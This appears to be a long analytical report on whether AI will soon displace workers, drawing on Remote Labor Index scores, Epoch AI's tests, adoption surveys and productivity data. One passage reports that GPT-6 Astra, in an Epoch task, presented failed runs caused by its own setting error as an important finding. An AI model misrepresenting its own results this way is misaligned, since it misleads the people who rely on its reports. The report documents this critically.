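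Matching conversations to tasks causes further errors, because the software usually has no information about the user's job. In OpenAI's data, Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Most of the other users were presumably editing a legal brief or a sales report as part of a larger task. Similarly, if a civil engineer asks Claude to write a program that calculates loads on a bridge, the software may count the request as a programmer's task. The 4% figure for architecture and engineering, which fits Marcus's phrase best, may therefore be one of the least reliable.

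Bick and colleagues conclude that measures built from chat records, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are "likely inaccurate" as guides to which occupations AI affects. Putting workers in the wrong group tends to make a real effect look smaller, so this inaccuracy weakens the unemployment finding a little. It probably doesn't overturn the finding, because better data would be unlikely to move many programmers into the same group as dishwashers.

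### Has the gap narrowed since?

In early 2025, Anthropic's first Economic Index report found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4%. These figures cannot be compared directly with observed coverage, which also accounts for working time and automation.

Anthropic has released two Economic Index reports since Massenkoff and McCrory's paper. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) was published on March 24 but covers a week in February, so it can't show what has changed since Marcus's article. The June 2026 report does not update the theoretical and observed figures for each occupational group. In November, the index's online dashboard still listed June 26 as its last update.

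Observed coverage has probably still risen, because people now leave more of the work to Claude. According to the June report, someone writing a blog post in Claude's ordinary chat or in Cowork, its tool for office tasks, typically goes back and forth with Claude 13 times. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the typical user gives a single instruction. If a worker switches from going back and forth to giving one instruction, the task's weight could double from 0.5 to 1, even though she uses AI for the same tasks as before.

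For the same report, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and asked what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed coverage of their occupations and lower than the theoretical figures. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own jobs in that time, but over a third put a junior colleague's risk above 60%. The survey left out infrequent users, about 30% of respondents worked in computing, and only 12% were women, so the results are weak evidence about workers in general.

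McCrory repeated the comparison in July with newer government data and again found no relative rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations where Claude automates the most. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory doubted that AI would noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. McCrory also wrote that hiring of young workers in these occupations had slowed over the past year, so the weaker of the paper's two employment findings has held up so far.

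Anthropic is an example of a company that uses AI about as much as it can. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Output per person rose in programming, sales and the processing of contracts. But people became the bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

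Anthropic sells the technology and employs unusually skilled people, so other companies may not get the same results. But it still needed staff despite using agents heavily, which fits Marcus's claim that AI more often augments jobs than replaces them. Its hiring preferences did change. Junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical openings, although a growing company can cut that share and still hire more juniors than before. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now emphasize autonomy and judgment more than technical expertise, and a 22-year-old applicant would find those qualities hard to demonstrate.

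## What AI agents can complete, October 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic's usage data doesn't distinguish work AI can't do from work nobody has given it. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), the test Marcus cites, avoids this problem by giving agents real assignments. His figure of less than 4.5% was right in April 2026, but by November the best score was 41.3%.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests, published the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including video, product design, architecture and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single projects. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some had taken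 more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

Each project consists of a brief that describes the work, any files the client supplied, and a professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the files but not the professional's version, and its instructions forbid it to ask the client questions.

Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides the score. The score is 1 if a reasonable client would not accept the work, 2 if it is as good as the professional's, and 3 if it is better. The automation rate is the share of projects that score a 2 or a 3. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that 40 judges took part at launch. They agreed with one another 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every success and a random sample of 50 projects, and found no wrongly rejected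 work in that sample.

The score is a share of projects, though Marcus describes it as a share of jobs. A project is much bigger than most of the tasks in Anthropic's study, but it is only part of a job. A freelance jewelry designer might finish dozens of projects in a year. She also has to find clients, work out what they really want, agree on a price and make changes when they don't like the result, none of which the index tests.

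The index leaves out some kinds of projects, so its automation rate isn't the share of all remote work that AI can do. It excludes projects that require teamwork, contact with the client or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded, which probably makes the rate higher than it would be for all remote work. It also excludes content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects in 2025, and that makes the rate lower.

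The Remote Labor Index's creators keep 230 of its 240 projects private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also makes the test difficult for outsiders to check. The research group Epoch AI lists the test's quality as "Not enough info" in its catalog of AI tests.

### How people judge a project

One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends, instead of the original's rectangular emerald cut. The client asked for a 3D model of the new ring and realistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold, and supplied a photograph of the old ring and a table of its specifications.

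A judge reads the brief and looks at the professional's ring, then opens everything the agent delivered. The client asked for the 3D model as well as images, so good images alone aren't enough. Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that led the index in July, produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone in place, were crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that a client would not accept the ring as finished work.

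Fable 5 therefore gets no credit for this project, just as if it had delivered an empty file. At launch, judges found corrupted or unusable files in 18% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and poor quality in 46%. Some submissions had more than one of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The automation rate counts only acceptable work, so agents could improve a great deal on such submissions without raising it.

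For an architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model of the room was a malformed block. A judge who looked only at the picture would have missed the faulty model. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%.

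### The scores

The scores up to July 2026 come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the November score comes from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page on the model. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Date | Highest-scoring agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
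| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

The Decoder and others initially reported Fable 5's score as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article on the July results, explains that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The final figure implies that Fable 5 succeeded in three of the remaining 22 projects.

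Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in Anthropic's November table, far ahead of the other models. Its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a single project, which is too small to be meaningful. With 240 projects, the margin of error on each score is about five or six percentage points, so the increase from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is far too large to be chance.

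The early scores were so low that a handful of projects decided the ranking. In a commentary on the launch results, Scale AI concluded that the data did not support "the fear of imminent, widespread automation", because the best agent had failed 97.5% of the time. That was a fair description of October 2025, but a single score can't show whether automation is imminent. Judging that requires knowing how fast the score is rising, and six successes were too few to tell. Marcus made the same mistake if he meant the 4.5% figure as evidence about the years ahead.

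### Better models or better tools?

Part of the improvement came from giving agents more resources. At launch they could spend up to $30 per project on computing, and they spent $2.34 on average. By July they had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics chip when they needed one, and more than 30 professional programs for jobs such as 3D modeling and sound editing. The spending limit had risen to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to run.

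The Center for AI Safety also added a "worker-critic loop". One agent does the work and another reviews it as a demanding client would, opening the files and comparing them with the brief. The first agent then makes corrections until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. The center found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. It reports that the loop improved results but does not say by how much.

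Better tools may explain about half of the increase in published scores between April and July, but probably not much more. Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% with the earlier tools, and its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 8.3% with the new ones. Even if Opus 4.8 was no better, the new setup only doubled the score. Fable 5 then scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with similar tools, and its larger budget mostly made up for its higher prices.

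The jump in November is harder to attribute to tools. Fable 5.1's 17.9% is close to what Fable 5 scored in July, which suggests that the setup hadn't changed in a way that mattered much. If Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in the same way, almost all of the difference in their scores comes from the model. Fable 5.2 also didn't need the most thinking time available, since Anthropic ran it at "high" effort and the other models at their maximum.

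The distinction hardly matters to an employer, because a company that buys an AI agent gets the model and the tools together. It matters more for forecasts, because many of the gains from the new tools could happen only once, such as those from giving an agent a 3D modeling program when it had none.

### What a 41% success rate is worth

An agent that fails most of the time can still save an employer work. Suppose a design studio has 100 projects that would each take a designer 12 hours. The studio tries an AI agent on every project, spends an hour checking each result, and has a designer start from scratch whenever the result isn't good enough.

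| Agent's success rate | Hours spent checking | Hours spent designing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 4% | 100 | 1,152 | 1,252 |
| 16% | 100 | 1,008 | 1,108 |
| 41% | 100 | 708 | 808 |

With the best agent available in April, the studio would have worked more hours than it would have without AI. With the best agent in July it would have saved 8% of its hours, and with the best in November, a third. An agent saves time when its success rate exceeds the time needed to check its work divided by the time needed to do the work without it, which here is one-twelfth, or about 8%. The best agents probably passed that point between Marcus's article and July.

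The invented figures may make AI look worse than it is, because a designer could often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. The judges in the original study also needed only 11 minutes per comparison. But they could compare each submission with the professional's version, which a real client wouldn't have, and many of the agents' submissions had glaring errors that made them easy to reject. Checking will take longer as the errors become subtler.

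Agents may also succeed mostly on the cheaper projects. At launch, the six projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, or about $290 each, while the average project in the index was worth about $600. If the same is true of Fable 5.2, the 41% of projects it can do make up less than 41% of the index's total value.

In July, AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. In software, by contrast, AI is less reliable on longer tasks. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and testing a fast video game as examples of work that skilled people do quickly but the models still can't do, whereas AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

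This is good evidence for Marcus's fourth reason, that AI is jagged. But jaggedness protects a worker only if her job includes enough of the things AI does badly. A freelancer who mainly transcribes music was still fairly safe in July, but one who makes logos was in trouble even in 2025, because logo design was among the few things agents could already do well.

### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

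Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could do the work of its own staff. In February 2026 one of its senior researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI some of his regular tasks, and it failed all of them. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI presented this kind of test as a way around the weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks, because the person who normally does the work knows what a good result looks like.

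By October, Epoch had turned the idea into a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch scored the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

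Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Such a report could have clear prose, correct statistics and a sensible structure, and so meet most of the requirements on a checklist, but still be worse than useless because its main conclusion is wrong.

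AI can have a high average score but a low rate of success, even when no single mistake is very serious. For example, if a client accepts work only when it meets all ten requirements, and AI has the same independent chance of meeting each one, the work is less likely to be accepted than to meet any given requirement.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
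| 75% | 6% |
| 84% | 17% |
| 92% | 43% |
| 99% | 90% |

In this example, an agent that meets 65% of the requirements almost never produces acceptable work. Real mistakes tend to occur together, so the true figures would be less extreme. But the arithmetic may help explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index stayed near zero for months and then rose sharply. Meeting 92% of the requirements instead of 84% would be enough to raise Fable 5.1's score to roughly that of Fable 5.2.

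People can underestimate or overestimate this kind of improvement. When AI meets two-thirds of the requirements, people who see it fail every time may conclude that it is nowhere near ready. After its success rate doubles, they may imagine a great leap in intelligence when it is just making half as many mistakes.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models in Epoch's test, including those two, met the standard for employees. This result qualifies the 41.3%, because Epoch's tasks involve more judgment and depend on knowing how the organization works. Agents did worst when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or decide for themselves what mattered.

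Epoch found one task that AI could do, which was making basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch removed chart-making from the October test and now partly automates it in its daily work. The remaining tasks are harder, so the 65% average understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. The newsletter that announced the October results also advertised openings in research and design.

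Another result is evidence against AI replacing whole jobs. METR, the research group whose task measurements Shumer cited in February, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. METR (2026) found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development. Much of that work is programming, one of the things AI does best. If AI still can't do parts of the jobs of researchers at AI companies, the same is true of most other office jobs.

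### Charts, floor plans and other visual work

Marcus's fifth reason was that models have trouble beyond language, and there was plenty of evidence for this at the start of 2026. The Washington Post (2026) found that data graphics AI had made for one of the freelance projects seemed adequate at first glance, but some countries had no data, labels overlapped and legends had the wrong colors. Mazeika and colleagues found that many agents failed, especially in architecture and game development, because they couldn't visually check their work for mistakes.

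Anthropic's November table shows how much has changed, and how unevenly.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 64.4% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 87.2% | 79.5% | 89.3% |
| Office work, share of rubric (AA-Briefcase) | 61.5% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 66.1% |
| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 39.4% | 29.8% | 64.9% |

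The best models now read charts correctly about three-quarters of the time. This is still a weakness, since an analyst who misread one chart in four would probably lose their job. But Fable 5.1, released only shortly before Fable 5.2, read fewer than half correctly. Fable 5.1 still makes acceptable charts for Epoch, because a model can produce a chart by writing code and needs good vision only to check it.

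The Remote Labor Index is probably the best evidence on visual work, since many of its projects involve video, 3D models, graphic design or floor plans. An agent with poor vision would be unlikely to complete 41% of the projects. Fable 5.2 also leads a test of building interactive 3D scenes, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). That test only compares AI models with each other, so it doesn't measure whether a paying client would accept the scenes.

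Speed also limits agents on work that involves a screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, down from about 75 for its predecessor. (The table uses a different version of this computer test.) Agents can work through the night and several can run at once, so 40 minutes is acceptable for updating customer records, but it is much too slow for a dental receptionist with a patient at the desk.

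Marcus's fifth reason has therefore weakened considerably since April. It still holds for work where one misread drawing is expensive, such as structural engineering, but no longer for jobs that involve pictures in general.

### Robots and manual work

Marcus's sixth reason, that most physical work is far beyond current AI, holds up better. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, so its rising scores are not evidence that AI could replace a plumber or a nurse.

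General AI models, which most people use for writing and programming, are getting better at controlling robots in simulation. On RoboDojo Sim, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than twice Fable 5.1's score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also mentions that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

Tasks are easier for a robot in simulation than in the real world, however. When a simulated robot drops a pan, the program restarts and nothing is damaged. Simulators also simplify friction, soft materials and worn parts, all of which a plumber deals with when he reaches behind a sink to loosen a corroded pipe. A robot that succeeded at such repairs 65% of the time would cause water damage in many homes. The plumber also has to drive to the house, find the leak and explain the cost of the repair to the owner.

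Speed and cost matter more for robots than for software. A chatbot can serve another thousand customers as soon as someone pays for the computing, but a company that wants a thousand more robots has to build, deliver and repair them. If a robot takes four hours to do a job that takes a plumber one, it has to cost less than a quarter as much per hour to be worth using. Waymo's cars, for comparison, already replace some human driving but took years to spread after they first worked.

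For nurses, carpenters and chefs, "anytime soon" therefore still looks like a sound forecast, at least if it means the next few years. The simulated scores are a reason not to extend it much further. They measure how well a model can decide what a robot should do next, one of the things that has held robots back. If that problem is close to being solved, the remaining obstacles are hands, sensors and prices, and progress on those doesn't require a new theory of intelligence.

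### Does AI still need radical advances?

Within about seven months of Marcus's article, the best score on the test he cited had risen from 4% to 41% of projects. Fable 5.2 is a direct descendant of the models he was writing about, with more capable software around it. If agents can improve that much without a radical advance, they may well be able to go much further without one.

Marcus could reasonably reply that completing freelance projects is not the same as displacing workers. He could also argue that the last gains in reliability will be the hardest. If a project has ten requirements, an agent has to meet each one 99% of the time to complete about nine projects out of ten, and current models may be unable to become that reliable. Epoch's November results fit this argument, because the most advanced models available still failed to produce work that Epoch would accept from an employee.

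The index is harder to reconcile with Marcus's point in November that business has no equivalent of Lean. No program can certify that a tree-care company will like its advertisement or that a ring has properly shaped prongs. People judge the projects in the index because the AI judge was so unreliable. Agents have therefore also improved quickly at work that no program can check, although software and mathematics remain easier for them.

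Marcus's forecast of a decade looks worse whether or not an agent that uses software tools counts as a radical advance. He has long argued that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic systems, such as programs that follow explicit rules. An agent that writes and runs its own code, operates a 3D modeling program and has a critic check the result does some of this. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can work for days and direct more than a thousand other agents. If Marcus regards this as the kind of advance he meant, it arrived in months rather than a decade. If he doesn't, a large part of the work he used as evidence didn't require such an advance.

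He could avoid this dilemma by naming a test in advance. In 2025 he helped write a paper that tried to define AGI, as did Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who also worked on the Remote Labor Index. The paper measures AI against the mental abilities of a well-educated person. This standard is clearer than "radical", but it is for general intelligence, and AI could displace many workers without meeting it.

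Mazeika and colleagues make an argument much like Amodei's, and it should worry Marcus more than the scores do. An AI that could do all of today's remote work would have such broad abilities that it could probably also learn whatever new jobs people moved to. AI can't do all of that work yet, since it scores 41% on a test that leaves out clients and colleagues. But the argument starts to matter before AI can finish every project, because displaced designers will have fewer jobs to move to if agents are improving at animation, data analysis and architecture at the same time.

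## Business adoption, productivity and returns through 2026

Marcus's ninth reason is that AI has so far had only a modest effect on productivity and that most companies "aren't getting huge returns" on it. It is easy to confuse a firm using AI with its workers getting more done, the firm earning more, or the country producing more per hour of work, but any of these can happen without the next. For example, a law firm may pay for AI that its lawyers don't use. A lawyer who drafts contracts faster may go home earlier. If every firm drafts faster, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to clients as lower fees.

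### How many businesses and workers use AI

In the same passage, Marcus exaggerated when he wrote that "every company is investing in AI". According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The latest figure, which Lichtenberg reported in December, is 25.0%, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

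The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks, so a bakery whose owner asked ChatGPT to write one advertisement counts as using AI. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and the share of businesses saying yes was about 10%. The share then jumped to about 18% because of the new wording. The bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share has kept rising since, so the new term probably hasn't confused many businesses.

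AI use varies widely by industry and firm size. In computing and publishing, more than 60% of firms use AI. Willison's averages for the months up to October are 40.7% for businesses with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% for those with fewer than 50. Because most American businesses are very small, the Census share understates how many people work for an employer that uses AI. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that the 18% of firms using AI last winter accounted for 32% of employment.

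Other surveys produce very different numbers, mostly because they ask different people about different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of them. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, counts how many of its US customers paid for an AI product in a given month. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work (*Artificial Intelligence*). The GenAI Adoption Tracker, described in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), asks working adults under 65 about generative AI only.

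| Group | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census Bureau) | Any business function, last two weeks | late 2026 | 25.0% |
| US businesses that are Ramp customers | Paying for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| McKinsey's respondents | Their organization uses AI regularly in at least one function | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |
| US employees (Gallup) | At work, at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
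| US employees (Gallup) | At work, daily | August 2026 | 16% |
| US workers aged 18 to 64 (GenAI Adoption Tracker) | Generative AI for their job | May 2026 | 45.2% |

Marcus was writing for managers of large companies, and "every company" is close to true of those. But using AI a few times a year can't change a job much. Daily use rose slowly from 13% of employees in February to 16% in August. Daily use is 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and no higher than 17% in any other industry.

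### How much more workers get done

Most people who use AI at work think it helps them. In May, Gallup found that 65% of employees at organizations with AI thought it had improved their productivity. In McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the share was 80%.

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and lost time reading and correcting its output.

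Sceptics often cite that result without mentioning METR's second trial, which it started in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new participants 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are likely to be the tasks where it helps most. So the slowdown had probably turned into a speedup within a year, and coding agents have improved a lot since then.

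Trials in other kinds of office work had better results from the start. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas in one-day workshops, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Results like this make managers wonder whether they need both people. However, a proposal is only the first step, and the company still has to test, manufacture and sell the product.

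In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft, report on a larger trial that followed 7,137 office workers at 66 firms through their ordinary work. A random selection of them got access to Microsoft's AI assistant for six months. By the second half of the trial, those who used it were spending two hours less on email each week and working less outside normal hours. But the researchers found no change in how many tasks they did or which ones, so their employers may have gained very little.

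Across the whole economy, the savings are still small. The GenAI Adoption Tracker estimates that American workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours in May and saved 2.2% of all working hours. That is about 20 minutes saved per hour of AI use, or 53 minutes per 40-hour week when averaged over all workers, including those who never use it. The estimate relies on workers' own reports, and METR's first trial is a reason to treat it with caution.

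### Whether firms earn more

Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credit AI with at least some effect on their organization's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Only about 6% report a significant impact that accounts for at least 5% of operating profit, also little changed from 2025. This supports Marcus's statement that most companies aren't getting huge returns.

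The 37% records what respondents believe, and few of them can know what their organization would have earned without AI. The share can also stay flat while AI's contribution grows, since a company where that contribution rose from 0.5% to 4% of profit would give the same answer in both years. McKinsey finished the survey on June 8, before the release of agents that could complete even a sixth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the results can't show whether those agents pay off.

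*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, early 2026) reports similar results from a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had affected neither their productivity nor their employment over the previous three years.

Returns also differ between companies that buy AI and companies that build it. According to Lichtenberg, companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and facilities in 2026. If competition drives the price of AI down, much of that spending could be a bad investment for the builders even as their customers benefit from the lower prices. So neither a crash in AI shares nor a boom in data centers would show whether AI is useful at work.

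### National productivity

Labor productivity is the value of what businesses produce divided by the hours people work. It grew 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the Second World War, though higher than the roughly 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

Some headlines gave a higher growth figure. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) uses the annualized rate, which is how much productivity would grow in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace. Productivity actually rose about 0.9% in the quarter. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annualized rate of only 0.3%. Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the yearly figure is a better guide.

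It's hard to tell how much of the 2.1% is due to AI. If workers spent all the time they save on producing more, saving 2.2% of hours would raise productivity by slightly more than 2.2%. Spread over the three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, that is about 0.6 percentage points a year. If they used half of the time that way, it would be about 0.3 points, which would be very hard to distinguish from everything else that affects the economy. Productivity has also grown consistently since the pandemic, as Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) points out, and few people used AI at work for much of that period.

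"Modest" is therefore a fair word for the national effect, both in April and now. An extra 0.6 points a year would still be a large contribution from a single technology, so a modest effect doesn't mean AI is a failure.

### Why returns arrive late

A firm's highest-paid people often have to check AI's work. If AI saves a junior accountant three hours on a report but a partner has to spend an extra hour reviewing it, the firm may gain nothing.

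Speeding up one step also does little for a process with many steps. Suppose a bank takes 30 days to approve a mortgage, three of them spent preparing documents. If AI prepares the documents instantly, the customer still waits 27 days, because the appraisal, the signatures and the queue for approval haven't changed. The bank has to redesign the process to get more out of AI, and few organizations have done so. Only 14% of employees in Gallup's survey strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organization works. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the most successful companies redesign their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones. McKinsey earns money by helping companies do this,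 but the finding fits the other evidence.

An AI system also needs access to the right data. To answer a customer's question about a refund, it has to see the order, the payment and the return, which may be in three old databases that don't work together. A company must decide what the AI may read and change, and a cautious company will take months to do so.

Mistakes in risky work can do serious harm, and tests don't always reveal them in advance. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that a software company sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed most cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor already suspected an infection.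 Hospitals that remember this will want long trials before they rely on the next tool.

People have to learn what AI is good for, and many get little help. Only 26% of employees told Gallup in August that their organization had communicated a clear plan for AI. Employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. This may be partly because managers have more reason to encourage AI in teams where it works well.

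About one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said running costs had limited their organization's use of AI.

### Do organizations set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles like these will determine how fast AI changes the economy. They compare AI mainly with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

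Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. According to Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to redesign the trials and don't treat the delay as permanent or as proof that the sceptics are right.

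In a July lecture to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that there is no milestone companies might reach in the lab "that will suddenly put us all out of work". He made an exception to the wider framework for a sharp break with the past, such as AI that keeps improving itself.

This is a better argument for Marcus's conclusion than most of his own nine reasons, because it would hold even if a model could do every task in an accountant's job.

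However, the comparison with electricity may not hold for agents that can finish whole projects. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory, but a company that already sends design work to freelancers can send the same brief to an agent. It already knows how to describe the job, check the result and ask for changes. Klarna could switch to a chatbot quickly partly because it had already outsourced its customer service. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. The software vendors lost those sales without any change in how they themselves worked.

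New firms can also avoid the problem, because they have no old workflow to change. If an accounting firm starts in 2027 with five people and a hundred agents and charges half as much as its rivals, those rivals may lose clients and cut jobs even if they never adopt AI. This would still take time, because clients are slow to leave an accountant they trust, but it wouldn't depend on how quickly the old firms reorganize.

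*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that has no bearing on whether they are right. The more important disagreement is about how much of the delay in adoption comes from the technology. If an agent makes few enough mistakes, its work needs less checking, and if it can work with messy databases, the company doesn't need to tidy them first. But better AI doesn't determine who pays when a patient dies, or shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

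The pace will therefore probably vary widely. Organizations will hold AI back for many years in hospitals, courts and government offices, but probably much less in translation, graphic design, simple programming and customer service, where companies already buy work by the piece and a bad result rarely does lasting harm.

### What modest returns imply for jobs

Modest returns are good evidence that mass displacement hasn't happened yet. If AI had taken over 10% of the country's working hours and output had stayed the same, the remaining 90% would be producing everything, and productivity would have risen by 11%. Productivity growth of 2.1% a year is too low for that. It is consistent with smaller losses, or with larger ones if the displaced workers had moved to jobs in which they produce much less.

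Most businesses also report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. When the Census Bureau asked last winter how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). These are shares of businesses, not workers, so a restaurant that hired one person counts as much as a bank that cut a thousand.

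Low returns also give a firm less reason to replace people now. If AI saves each of 50 accountants two hours a week, the firm would have to redistribute the remaining work to cut even two posts. Many firms will put off such cuts at least until a recession forces them to save money.

But employers make decisions based on what they expect, as Dorsey did at Block. Training an insurance claims specialist takes years, so an insurer that expects agents to handle most claims by 2029 has a reason to stop taking trainees in 2026, even if AI hasn't yet earned it any money. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. Across the US workforce, that would be roughly a million jobs.

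In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but only about half that share now report that it did. This year, 39% expect a reduction in the next year. If they overestimate by the same proportion, AI will have shrunk the workforce at about one in five organizations by the summer of 2027.

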